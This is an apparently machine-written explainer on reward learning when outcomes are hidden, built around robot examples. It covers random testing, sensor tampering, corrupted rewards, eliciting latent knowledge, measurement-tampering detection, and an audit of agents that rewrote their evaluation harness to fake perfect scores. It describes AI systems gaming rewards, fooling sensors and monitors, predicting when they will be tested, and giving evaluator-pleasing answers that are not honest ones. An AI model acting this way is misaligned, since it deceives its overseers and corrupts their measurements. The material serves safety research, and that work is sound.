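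Assuming the worst helps only if some alternative has a known result. Without a swab, neither cleaning method has a known hygiene result, so the worst case is equally bad for both. If the robot can observe the resources each method uses, it will choose wiping because wiping uses fewer.

A reward model can also generalize from inspected situations to others. Mohammedalamen and Bowling showed their robot its rewards only in the left half of a room, and it learned to water plants correctly in both halves. But when they put cacti in the right half, where the robot never saw the penalty for watering them, it watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though its input distinguished the two.

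To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models on the same observed rewards and optimised the policy against the least favourable of ten models drawn at random. In a room with unfamiliar plants, the robot then watered one kind at about a fifth of the previous rate and watered familiar plants slightly more. This caution depends on the models disagreeing about something unfamiliar. If a contaminated board looks just like hundreds of boards that passed their tests, and the robot cleaned it in the same way, the models will all give it a high score.

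### Testing at random

Developers can avoid relying on a prediction by testing attempts at random. Suppose they test each board with probability q, and let D be 1 if they test it and 0 if they don't. If R is the true reward, they can train on

r̂ = D × R/q.

With q = 0.01, a board that passes its test earns 100 and every untested board earns 0. The average is q × R/q = R, so the reward is correct on average for any policy, and training on it favours policies with higher true reward. Counting untested boards as zero doesn't bias the average here because the robot can't influence which boards get tested.

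The drawback is noise. The variance of r̂ is E[R²]/q − (E[R])², which grows roughly as 1/q. Developers can reduce it by starting from a predicted reward m, such as an image score, and using the tests only to correct the prediction:

r̂ = m + D × (R − m)/q.

This is also correct on average, even when the prediction is poor. Its variance is Var(R) + E[(R − m)²] × (1 − q)/q. The table compares the two when 95 percent of boards are safe and the prediction is 0.95 for every board.

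| Share of boards tested | Variance without prediction | Variance with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 8.6 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 94 | 4.8 |

Without the prediction, a robot tested on 1 percent of its boards needs about 2,000 times as many boards to estimate its average reward as accurately as with full testing. With the prediction, it needs 100 times as many boards, so the number of tests is the same as with full testing. If m is the best possible image score, its remaining error, E[Var(R | o)], determines how many tests the developers need. The tests also reveal the policy change that made the original image reward misleading. If the robot switches to wiping, a board that looks clean still gets a predicted score of 0.875, but failed tests bring the average down to 0.20.

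Rare damage takes more tests to rule out. If at least 1 percent of boards are contaminated, the chance that n randomly chosen boards all pass is at most 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5 percent at n = 299, so after 299 clean tests the developers can be 95 percent confident that contamination is rarer than 1 percent. If they test one board in a hundred, they need about 30,000 cleaned boards to reach 299 tests. If one test fails, the same conclusion requires 473 tests. Showing that contamination is rarer than one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean tests. These figures apply only to the policy that cleaned the tested boards, so the developers need to test again after any further training.

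### What can spoil a random test

The calculations above assume that the choice of which boards to test doesn't depend on how they look. If a technician swabs only the boards with visible smudges, no number of swabs will show how many spotless boards are contaminated. Developers can still test suspicious boards more often if they record the test probability q(o) for each appearance and divide by that instead of q. Boards of every appearance must still have some chance of being tested. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) meets this requirement by setting a minimum test probability for every case in its method for choosing which cases to label when labels are limited.

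The robot also must not be able to predict the tests. Suppose the developers test one board in ten and the robot can tell which, perhaps because the technician has already laid out a swab. With the original costs and success rates, a robot that disinfects those boards and wipes the rest appears to earn 0.88 per board, compared with 0.70 for always disinfecting, but the true value of its strategy is about 0.21. Training could find this strategy without the robot understanding what a swab is for, because disinfecting earns higher rewards when a swab is visible.

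Drawing lots after the robot has finished removes the cue, but the schedule can still reveal whether a board will be tested. *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) analyses a learner that divides time into blocks of k rounds and makes one observation at a random moment in each. This works well if the learner's choices can't affect the outcome it is trying to predict. But a robot that noticed the test in a block would know that it could wipe the remaining boards in that block without being tested. A separate draw for every board avoids this.

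The test has to measure what the user cares about, and hygiene tests often disagree with one another. A test can also miss cases. If a swab detects only half of the contaminated boards, 299 clean results show only that contamination is rarer than 2 percent, and the developers need 598 to show that it is rarer than 1 percent.

A destructive test can meet all these conditions. The machinist can't sell a bearing after cutting it open, but if it was chosen at random, its condition is evidence about the ones left whole. A delayed test also works if the developers record what the robot did, so that they can match the result to the right attempt.

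### Mixing cheap labels with costly ones

Developers usually have many cheap judgments and a few reliable ones, and have to decide how to divide their budget between them. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice with language models that answered yes-or-no questions about text. The cheap labels came from a small model that made many errors, and each cost a tenth as much as a correct label. They trained a larger model first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones, trying different mixtures for each budget. The table shows the best mixture they found for each budget, measured by the number of correct labels it could buy.

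| Budget | Share of labels that were cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Cheap labels were the best use of a small budget because the model could learn what the task was even from inaccurate labels. Once it had learned what it could from them, correct labels were a better use of the money. Larger models needed fewer labels of either kind. GPT-4o mini reached 92 percent on a different test with only ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, so adding cheap labels could improve it only slightly.

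These results may not carry over to hidden outcomes. The answers to the questions depended on text available to the model, and the cheap labels were right more often than chance. A cheap label for a cutting board would come from someone looking at a picture, and judgments by eye were almost useless for predicting bacteria in the Boston hospital. Thousands of such labels could train a model to find stains, but the information about bacteria would have to come from the swabs. The model would also need data on how the robot cleaned each board.

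Mallen and Belrose also tried using the correct labels on the examples the model was least sure about after training on the cheap labels. At a budget of 257, this raised accuracy from 77 to 79 percent, which is within the variation between runs. It could make results worse for the cutting board, because a model trained on appearances would be least sure about boards with faint smudges, and the laboratory would then test those and never the spotless ones. Training the prediction m on the cheap labels and choosing boards for the laboratory at random avoids this problem.

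## When the system can change what the sensors show

The robot can't reach a sealed swab on its way to a laboratory, but it can usually reach the camera above the cutting board. *Sensor tampering* means acting on the sensors or their data so that the outcome looks good whether or not it is. The state consists of the board, w, and the condition of the camera, c, so that o = O(w, c). Salmonella is passively hidden because it doesn't show in the image even when the camera works normally. A stain does show, but if the robot props a photograph of a clean board in front of the lens, a stained board and a clean one produce the same image. Tampering therefore turns states that would otherwise produce different images into look-alike states.

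Developers can check for this by swapping a stained board for a clean one by hand. If the swap changed the image before the robot started work but doesn't afterwards, something has altered the camera or its view. Swapping a contaminated board for a safe one wouldn't change the image either time.

A robot can alter the camera's view without tampering. For example, its wrist might pass between the camera and the board while the robot wipes a far corner, a movement it would make even if nobody were filming. Blocking the view this way requires no knowledge of the camera and only the arm's ordinary movements, and moving the camera solves the problem.

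Training can also select a policy because it blocks the view, as it did in 2017 with a simulated hand that hovered in front of an object. The policy needs no knowledge of the camera. It only has to block the view occasionally at first, so that training has something to reinforce. Developers can distinguish selected blocking from accidental blocking by moving the camera and retraining, because only selected blocking will tend to follow the camera.

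Replacing the camera feed requires more access than blocking it. The robot has to put a screen in front of the lens or gain write access to the images before the reward model receives them. A controller that only sets joint positions can block the view, but it can't overwrite a video file. Replacements that take more steps also require more knowledge. A robot might break a cable by accident and then learn to do it again, but it is unlikely to log in to the camera's computer and play an old recording by chance. To do that, it would have to work out how its actions will change the images.

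### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed an agent with complete control over its own observations. Their *delusion box* sits between the world and the agent. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also gives the box a program, d, which converts what the world sends into what the agent observes:

o = d(o_world).

At first the program leaves everything unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would change the program after exploring enough to learn about the box.

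An agent that maximises reward programs the box to output the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p). The agent therefore starts using the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For a robot that could earn 0.70 per board by disinfecting, that threshold is 77 percent.

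An agent whose goal is defined by its observations programs the box to show that the goal has been achieved, and one that maximises correct predictions programs it to produce predictable observations. Only the fourth agent, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI. But it would be of little use in a kitchen, because it doesn't prefer safe boards to contaminated ones.

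*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends another solution, which is to define the agent's objective on its model of the world instead of on its observations. A robot whose objective is a clean board gains nothing by putting a photograph in front of the lens if its model includes the photograph. The paper acknowledges that the model has to be accurate, so this solution doesn't extend to bacteria the robot can't detect.

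### Corrupted rewards

In Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, the fault can also be an accident. One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. They write the observed reward as

r(s) = C_s(R(s)),

where the *corruption function* C_s describes what happens to the true reward in state s. In the shower, C_s turns every reward into 1. In a normal state, it leaves the reward unchanged.

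Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when any true reward and any corruption are possible. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. These observations may be correct, but the true rewards could also be 0 and 0.4, with corruption raising them to 1 and 0.6. The robot can't distinguish these two worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it spends a fraction f of its time in the shower, it loses 0.4(1 − f) per step if the observations are correct and 0.4f if they are corrupted. The best compromise is f = 0.5, which loses 0.2 per step in both worlds, half of what the worst policy can lose. The theorem proves that every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy.

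The proof again pairs each world with a mirror image, in which each true reward R becomes 1 − R and the observed rewards stay the same. Any policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so an increase in one world means an equal decrease in the other.

Limiting the number of corrupt states does not necessarily prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which at most two states were corrupt, the agent could move to any state, and high rewards were common. An agent that maximised observed reward could still settle in a corrupt state with almost no true reward, as could one that treated observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. With 100 risky states, the average loss approached 0.99 per step. Each state's reward was observable only from that state, so the agent could not check it against observations from other states.

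They propose *decoupled feedback*, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. A person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worth nothing. If at most q states corrupt the feedback, the agent can learn a state's true reward from feedback about it in more than 2q different states. With q = 2, five reports are enough, because at least three must be correct. A single report is enough if it comes from a state known to be safe. The developers could photograph the cutting board at an inspection station that the robot can't reach, or send a swab to a laboratory.

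The guarantee assumes that every uncorrupted report gives the true reward. If five working cameras photograph a board with contamination that they can't detect, all five images look clean and the majority is wrong. Decoupling can therefore defeat tampering and still not reveal an outcome that is hidden without any tampering.

Everitt and colleagues also studied agents that choose at random among states with high observed rewards instead of always choosing the one with the highest. If 2 of 100 such states are corrupt, the agent ends up in a corrupt one 2 percent of the time. This works only if few of the states with high observed rewards are corrupt.

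### The SmartVault

Some AI systems plan by predicting the results of many possible actions, so they may find a form of tampering that no robot has tried. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate. One model uses the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video that would follow. People judge such videos, another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search picks the actions with the best predicted judgment.

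Some sequences of actions stop a thief. Others let the thief take the diamond but leave a fake in its place or show the camera a false picture. All of them produce a video of a diamond on its pedestal, so they get the same score. A sharper camera might reveal that the fake is glass, but it wouldn't help with a false picture, because the video would no longer depend on what was in the vault.

The planning system also has information that its evaluators lack. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the model must somehow represent what happens to the camera or the diamond. A policy that learned to block a camera's view because training rewarded it needs no such representation. Because the SmartVault's model has one, people could in principle ask it what happened, if they could train it to answer honestly.

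Christiano and colleagues support installing many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all. They also think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

### A hidden scale

Other researchers suggested keeping some sensors out of training. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes a version in which a model learns to predict the readings from one set of sensors, and people also see readings from a second set before they judge what happened. If the system tampers only with the first set, the second may reveal the tampering.

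Suppose a robot packs peaches into a crate, and its reward comes from a camera overhead. A scale under the crate records the weight but doesn't affect the reward. The robot learns to hold a peach just below the camera, so that the peach appears to be in the crate. The camera score is high, but the scale shows an empty crate. Training gives the robot no reason to fool the scale as well, and doing so, for example by putting a stone in the crate, would take extra effort.

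A second camera beside the first would be less useful, because the same peach could fool both. A held-back sensor works best when it measures something the tampering doesn't reproduce. The scale couldn't distinguish a bruised peach from a sound one even if the robot had never touched the camera.

ARC's main objection is that the system may discover the extra sensor, either by noticing it or by inferring its location from what the developers have done before. The packing robot, for example, might feel the crate sink slightly under a load. This does no harm as long as the scale doesn't influence training or planning. But if people use the scale when they judge attempts, a model that learns from their judgments can learn to predict both the camera and scale readings, and what people would conclude from them. A search for the best predicted judgment would then favour a plan that adds a stone.

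The scale can also influence training indirectly if developers discard every policy that fails the check and train another. Suppose 10 of 100 training runs produce a robot that packs peaches, 85 produce one that fools only the camera, and 5 produce one that fools both the camera and the scale. Fifteen robots pass the check, and 10 of them pack peaches, so a robot that passes has a 67 percent chance of packing peaches, compared with 10 percent before the check. Repeating the check can't raise that probability further. If the developers also adjust the training until the robots pass, they may make robots that fool both sensors more common.

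Another proposal was to train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, then use it to predict the readings of many sensors that nobody had installed. But the model is trained only on sensors that existed. If it can detect that a described sensor doesn't exist, its prediction may be meaningless. And if the system would have found and altered the sensor, the correct prediction may be the altered reading.

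Later experiments can fail too, because the system may have tampered with their equipment or because an experiment designed by an AI may itself do the tampering. Counting the steps needed to expose a problem may not reveal which states have been tampered with. ARC imagines a system that can spend 10N + 100 steps on tampering so that exposing it takes N steps. After 2,100 steps of tampering, exposure would take 200 steps. Faking signs of tampering in an untouched vault could take only 110 steps, so the untouched vault would look more suspicious by this measure.

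ARC claims only that these failures are possible. A packing arm with no network access is unlikely to defeat every experiment, but it could plausibly put a stone in a crate.

### Detecting false measurements in text

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing whether a model's internal activity reveals tampering. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In the *trusted* examples, the measurements always match the truth. In some of the untrusted examples, every measurement is positive but the true answer is negative. The task is to separate these fake positives from real ones without the true answers for the untrusted examples.

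In the simplest dataset, the text is a short program in which a protector and a robber change the contents of a simulated vault. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". A program can take the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and rewrite the functions that report the other two properties.

The researchers started from language models that had learned to predict the measurements. The table shows how well the models predicted whether all the measurements would be positive, and how well the detection methods then worked. The models' predictions are scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

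| Dataset | What the measurements check | Prediction AUROC | Detection of fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and description | 0.93 | Four methods clearly beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | A bank's website, a call to the bank and its transactions | 0.91 | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | 0.75 | The best method beat the baselines by less than true labels would allow |
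| Program correctness | Whether a program passes each test | 0.80 | No method clearly beat the baselines |

The baselines either trained a model on the trusted examples alone or used a model's confidence in its predictions of the measurements. Most of the other methods trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity. One probe learned to recognise examples where the measurements disagreed, in the hope that it would also respond to successful tampering. Another learned to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives would differ most from the trusted ones. A third learned from trusted examples after the researchers removed information about the combined measurement from the model's activity. The remaining method left the combined measurement out of the model's training for untrusted examples where any measurement was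 negative.

Roger and colleagues give two reasons for using several measurements. First, a failed attempt to tamper may make the measurements disagree, as when the camera shows a peach and the scale shows an empty crate. A detector can learn from such cases, which a single yes-or-no measurement can't provide. Second, measurements normally agree because they have a common cause, the peach in the crate. Tampering has to produce the agreement in some other way, and the model that predicts the measurements may represent the difference. One video can serve as several measurements because its parts have to be consistent with each other.

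The test was easier than a real case because the researchers created the discrepancies themselves, and no system was under pressure to avoid detection.

### Asking whether the cause is normal

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* builds on the idea of a common cause. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes collecting cases where the diamond really stayed in the vault and explaining, from the model's internals, why it predicts a diamond on camera. For a new plan with the same predicted picture, a detector would check whether that explanation still applies. Normally the picture stays the same because light reflects from the same stable object. If a thief swaps in a perfect replica between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason.

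Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, this method looks for unusual processing. It could therefore accept a strange scene that the model handles in the normal way and flag a familiar one that it doesn't. ARC suggested testing the method in a simple grid world where two cameras detect colours and a pressure plate measures weight. A robber may steal the diamond while other objects supply the right colour and weight, much like the stone on the hidden scale. ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation when it proposed the method.

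Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss salmonella, because the contaminated board looks clean for the normal reason that it has no stains.

By 2025, practical versions worked on some tasks and failed on others. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They trained detectors on easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether the detectors could recognise when a model used the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. The new names mattered because earlier tests had used the same name in every normal prompt, so a detector could just recognise that name. A robot's detector could make the same mistake by learning the lighting in the trusted videos.

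The best average AUROC was 0.85 for the model Mistral 7B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. It rose to 0.94 and 0.79 when the detectors could also use unlabelled test examples, which wouldn't be available the first time a system tampered. Averaged over detectors, AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.97 for arithmetic tasks but close to 0.5 for judging the sentiment of a text. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that high-stakes uses probably need better methods.

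An AUROC of 0.85 would leave developers with many false alarms. If the detector's scores for normal and tampered attempts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 77 percent of tampering would also flag 23 percent of normal attempts. If one attempt in a hundred involves tampering, about one flag in 31 would be correct. Developers could discard every flagged attempt, but training would then favour any tampering that the detector misses.

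### Agents that edited their own evaluation

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines AI agents that repeatedly rewrite their own *harness*, the code that runs them, scores them and chooses which version to keep. In one example, two lines in a mostly harmless edit replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it. This is the software equivalent of replacing a camera feed, and the agents could make such an edit because their job was to rewrite the harness.

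The researchers tested how well AI models could detect such edits by inserting tampering and matching harmless edits into recorded code changes. Claude Opus 5 classified 90.4 percent of them correctly, GPT 5.6 Luna 89.6 percent, and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 56.0 percent. When Luna had to find the edits itself, it caught 74.9 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits.

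The team then used Luna to audit published records of five self-improving systems. They reported tampering in 18 percent of iterations for AFlow, 30 percent for ScientistOne, 63 percent for DGM, 74 percent for HyperAgents and 85 percent for ADAS. These real edits had no verified labels, so false alarms may have inflated the figures. The definition of tampering also includes missing records and use of data without permission, as well as false scores, and it doesn't depend on what the agent intended.

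These auditors could read the edited code. If a robot replaces a camera's video, the new video may contain no comparable trace, so developers would need a record of the robot's actions or a sensor it hadn't altered. Wang and colleagues also found that tampering often persisted through the line of versions that led to the best-scoring agent. An edit that inflates the score used to select versions makes the version containing it more likely to be kept.

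## Asking the model what the camera does not show

Suppose a robot packs peaches while a model predicts what its sensors will record next. The model receives the camera images, the robot's commands and the torques in the gripper's joints. When the gripper squeezes a peach too hard, the picture may look normal, but the torques rise. The people who judge the robot see only the video. If the model has learned to infer hard squeezes from the torques, these people could try asking it whether the robot squeezed a peach too hard.

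*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report honestly what it believes about things its questioner can't observe. Christiano and colleagues posed it for cases like the SmartVault. If the model honestly answered that the diamond was gone, people could reject a plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge but don't define it formally. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact, and the model predicts better because of it. The peach model would show this sign if some internal quantity rose with grip force and helped it predict the next torque reading.

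### Two reporters with the same score

The simplest approach is to add a second output, called a *reporter*, to the prediction model. The reporter answers questions using the model's internal activity. People train it to match their own answers about only those attempts they are sure they understand, such as ones where the gripper visibly crushed a peach or barely touched it. They hope it will then answer honestly about squeezes that leave no visible mark.

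Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* finds the model's own representation of the squeeze and puts it into words. The other, which Christiano and colleagues call the *human simulator*, works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader name *evaluation simulator*, because the evaluator need not be a person.

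The two reporters give the same answers on the easy attempts, because people judge those correctly. If a hard squeeze leaves no mark, the direct translator reports the squeeze but the evaluation simulator doesn't. A robot trained on the evaluation simulator's answers would have the same incentive for deceptive inflation as one trained on human judgments.

### Three attempts to separate them

Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe one plausible case, however unlikely, in which it would fail.

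One strategy is to have a person control the system and try to fool a second person who is watching. The operator supplies the correct answers, so a reporter that imitates the watcher is wrong whenever the trick works. In one example, the operator exploits one of a hundred software weaknesses in the camera, and the watcher checks only a few others. But a reporter could simulate a more careful person who checks all hundred. It would match the operator's answers throughout training, then miss tampering that relied on physics no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but explaining everything the prediction model has learned might take far more computing power than training the model did.

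Another strategy is to penalise reporters for being complex or slow, since simulating a person's reasoning seems harder than looking up a fact. This depends on the prediction model. If the model represents a peach as a vast number of interacting atoms, determining from them whether the peach was squeezed too hard could take more work than predicting what a person would think of a picture. Christiano and colleagues see more promise in penalising computing time than complexity, because a direct translator can reuse inferences the prediction model has already made. They leave open whether some set of questions could make simulating a person reliably slower than direct translation.

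Developers could also compare answers across attempts. Suppose two peaches received almost the same squeeze, but only one has a visible bruise. A reporter that mentions the squeeze only for the bruised peach is probably simulating a viewer. However, such a reporter could learn which comparisons people make and keep its answers consistent enough to pass them. This would take extra computation, perhaps more than answering honestly, so Christiano and colleagues don't consider it settled whether these comparisons would work.

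The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* suggests that better data alone probably won't be enough, and that training will also have to depend on the model's internal structure. Even that may not expose a reporter that simulates the evaluation. Some proposals assumed that such a reporter would also help with other tasks that involve predicting people, but the center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the simulator is so scrambled internally that it doesn't help with those tasks.

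### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl and colleagues express the problem as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose nodes are facts about the world, an agent's decisions and its reward. An arrow from one fact to another means the first influences the second, and an arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

In a diagram for the packing robot, the grip force Y influences the torque readings. The agent receives these readings, the video and a question, and gives an answer D. The evaluator's verdict E depends only on the video, and the reward is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. The diagram has no arrow from Y to the reward, because developers can't directly reward an answer for matching a fact they don't observe.

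An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. It is *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world, given its observations. In one of the paper's examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. When they wrongly call a player offside and the referee repeats the call, the referee is honest but not truthful.

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. If the agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always right. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, as long as they could tell which answers were true.

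### What happens when the evaluator can be wrong

Suppose the gripper presses harder than 8 newtons in 200 of 1,000 training attempts without leaving a visible mark, and the agent can identify all 200 from the torques. The table shows how often each reporter would agree with three evaluators.

| Evaluator during training | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reads an accurate force gauge | 1,000 | 1,000 |
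| Reads the gauge but records 50 verdicts wrongly at random | 950 | 950 |
| Watches the video and misses all 200 hard squeezes | 800 | 1,000 |

An evaluator's mistake is *learnable* if the agent can predict it, meaning that the verdict the agent most expects differs from the answer it thinks most likely to be true. The evaluator who watches the video makes learnable mistakes, because the agent can predict that every squeeze will be called gentle, including the 200 that were hard according to the torques. In Theorem 5.1, Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. Random recording errors don't have this effect, because the correct verdict is still the most likely one on each attempt.

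Theorem 5.2 applies to the evaluator with the accurate gauge. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, rewarding truth favours the same behaviour during training as rewarding agreement with the evaluator. A training strategy that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may therefore produce an evaluation simulator.

The paper's weather example shows how the two can later diverge. An agent answers questions using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then learns that the wind sensor has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its answers are checked against a second weather station, the agent does best by ignoring the jammed sensor and inferring the wind from the other measurements, or from how often it is windy.

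Now suppose the evaluator relies on the jammed sensor instead. While the sensor worked, an honest agent and an evaluation simulator gave the same answers. Once it jams, the honest agent reports wind whenever the other measurements make it likely, while the evaluation simulator reports every day that there is no wind. The same would happen with the packing robot if its force gauge stuck at 5 newtons after training. An honest agent would still use the torques to report hard squeezes, but an evaluation simulator would report none.

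### How far the theorems reach

Theorem 5.2 shows that training could produce an evaluation simulator, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen. A strategy counts as indifferent if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either kind of agent. Real training methods tend to favour some solutions over others that score equally well, so a method might reliably produce honest reporters even if nobody can prove it. The Alignment Research Center expects ordinary training to work in its simplest test cases, such as the grid world with two cameras and a pressure plate, because simulating a person there should be no easier than answering honestly.

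The theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent in this sense, although the paper's abstract claims more broadly that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty. The theorem would not apply if developers could show that the honest reporter was always the simplest one with a perfect score, and that their training always found the simplest one. The counterexample about large prediction models shows why this would be hard to establish.

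A preference for simplicity can decide between reporters with equal scores, but under Theorem 5.1 the scores are not equal. With the evaluator who watches the video, the evaluation simulator matches all 1,000 verdicts, while the honest reporter matches only 800. The developers would have to correct the labels, leave out questions the evaluator can't judge, or accept a reporter that scores below the maximum. The guarantee also assumes that the agent behaves optimally. A real model would probably learn a pattern behind 200 mistakes in 1,000 attempts, but it might not learn one behind only three.

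Both theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so that "grip force" means the same thing to both. A real prediction model might have no single internal quantity that corresponds to grip force. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the agent's answer doesn't influence the evaluator's judgment. That assumption would fail if the reporter could persuade the evaluator that a peach was sound.

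*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model how good its evaluator is, varying the evaluator's quality during training, and later asking for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. For the packing robot, some verdicts might come from one blurred camera and others from several cameras and a force gauge. This would teach the model how verdicts change as the evidence improves. But if no evaluator in training could detect a certain kind of damage, an honest answer about it would depend on how the model extrapolated.

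### Reading answers from a model's internals

Developers can also look for an answer inside the model instead of training it to give one. A linear probe takes a list of numbers, h, from inside the model and calculates w·h + b. Developers train the probe by adjusting the weights w and the constant b so that the result matches known answers, without changing the model.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives an example of information that is missing from a model's answers. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a test where half the correct answers were "no". A probe on its internal activity got 89.8 percent right. The probe could usually tell true statements from false ones even when they contained the same words in a different order. The model failed to use this information in its answers, which doesn't require a motive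 to hide it.

*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes work by Mallen and colleagues on language models that, like those Johnston and colleagues tested, gave wrong answers when a prompt contained certain names. Probes in the middle layers could often recover the correct answer regardless of the model's output.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated an earlier test of a probe for deception in Llama 3.3 70B. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.963 on role-playing scenarios. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary responses, it caught 86.7 percent of deceptive ones. If one response in a hundred were deceptive, about 47 percent of the probe's flags would be correct, compared with about 3 percent for the anomaly detector described earlier. But the ordinary responses were to general instructions, and honest answers in tense role-playing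 scenarios might cause more false alarms.

Probes can have the same ambiguity as reporters. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if the true answer and the answer a model has been told to give always match in a probe's training data, nobody can tell which one the probe has learned. More test cases of the same kind won't help. Developers need cases where the two answers differ, such as squeezes that look gentle on video but that a force gauge recorded as hard. They can produce such cases for peaches, but perhaps not for tampering that nobody knows how to recognise.

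*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) avoids the need for correct labels by comparing a model's internal responses to several possible answers, much as an interrogator might check whether a suspect recognises a detail of a crime. The paper also notes doubts about an earlier label-free method, which may find the most prominent feature instead of the knowledge encoded in the model. In a model trained on human judgments, that feature could be what a viewer would believe.

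### What video models represent about physics

Video models seem to represent some physical facts that their output sometimes violates. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three models that generate video by gradually removing noise. They ran this process backwards on existing test videos, some of which showed impossible events such as objects vanishing or changing shape, and recorded each model's internal activity. They then used linear probes on these recordings to try to identify the impossible videos.

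For the best model, WAN-1.3B, the probes averaged 81.27 percent accuracy, compared with 71.36 percent for a version of V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict missing features of video. Probes on the compressed video that the generators receive were right half the time, no better than guessing. The generators had therefore turned information in the video into a form that a probe could use. Probes could also estimate a thrown ball's starting position and speed from the generators' internal activity, explaining at least 88 percent of the variation in speed. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) similarly reports that linear probes can accurately recover quantities involving motion, gravity and contact.

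*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) notes that a successful probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. When Esmati and colleagues disrupted individual layers, the layers that mattered most for generating plausible videos were not the ones where the probes worked best. These tests were also easier than recovering a hidden outcome, because all the relevant evidence was visible in the videos.

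Force is much harder to recover. In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) probed 13 image, video and robot models using two sets of recordings with measured forces. In one, people opened drawers, doors and cabinets with an instrumented gripper; in the other, they remotely controlled robots performing more than 140 tasks. The probes could usually detect contact, but none explained more than 17 percent of the variation in force during contact. For the strongest tenth of forces in the gripper recordings, even the best probes were wrong by more than 6 newtons on average. Errors that large would make an 8-newton limit hard to enforce.

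Even detecting contact depended partly on knowing the task. On the robot recordings, the reported probes had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76, while a prediction from the task's average force, without any video, reached 0.68.

Training on robot data didn't reliably help either. Tristram and colleagues compared four robot-trained models with their base models. Only DreamZero tracked changes in force better than its base model, and only on the gripper recordings. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to imitate a demonstrated movement without representing the force behind it.

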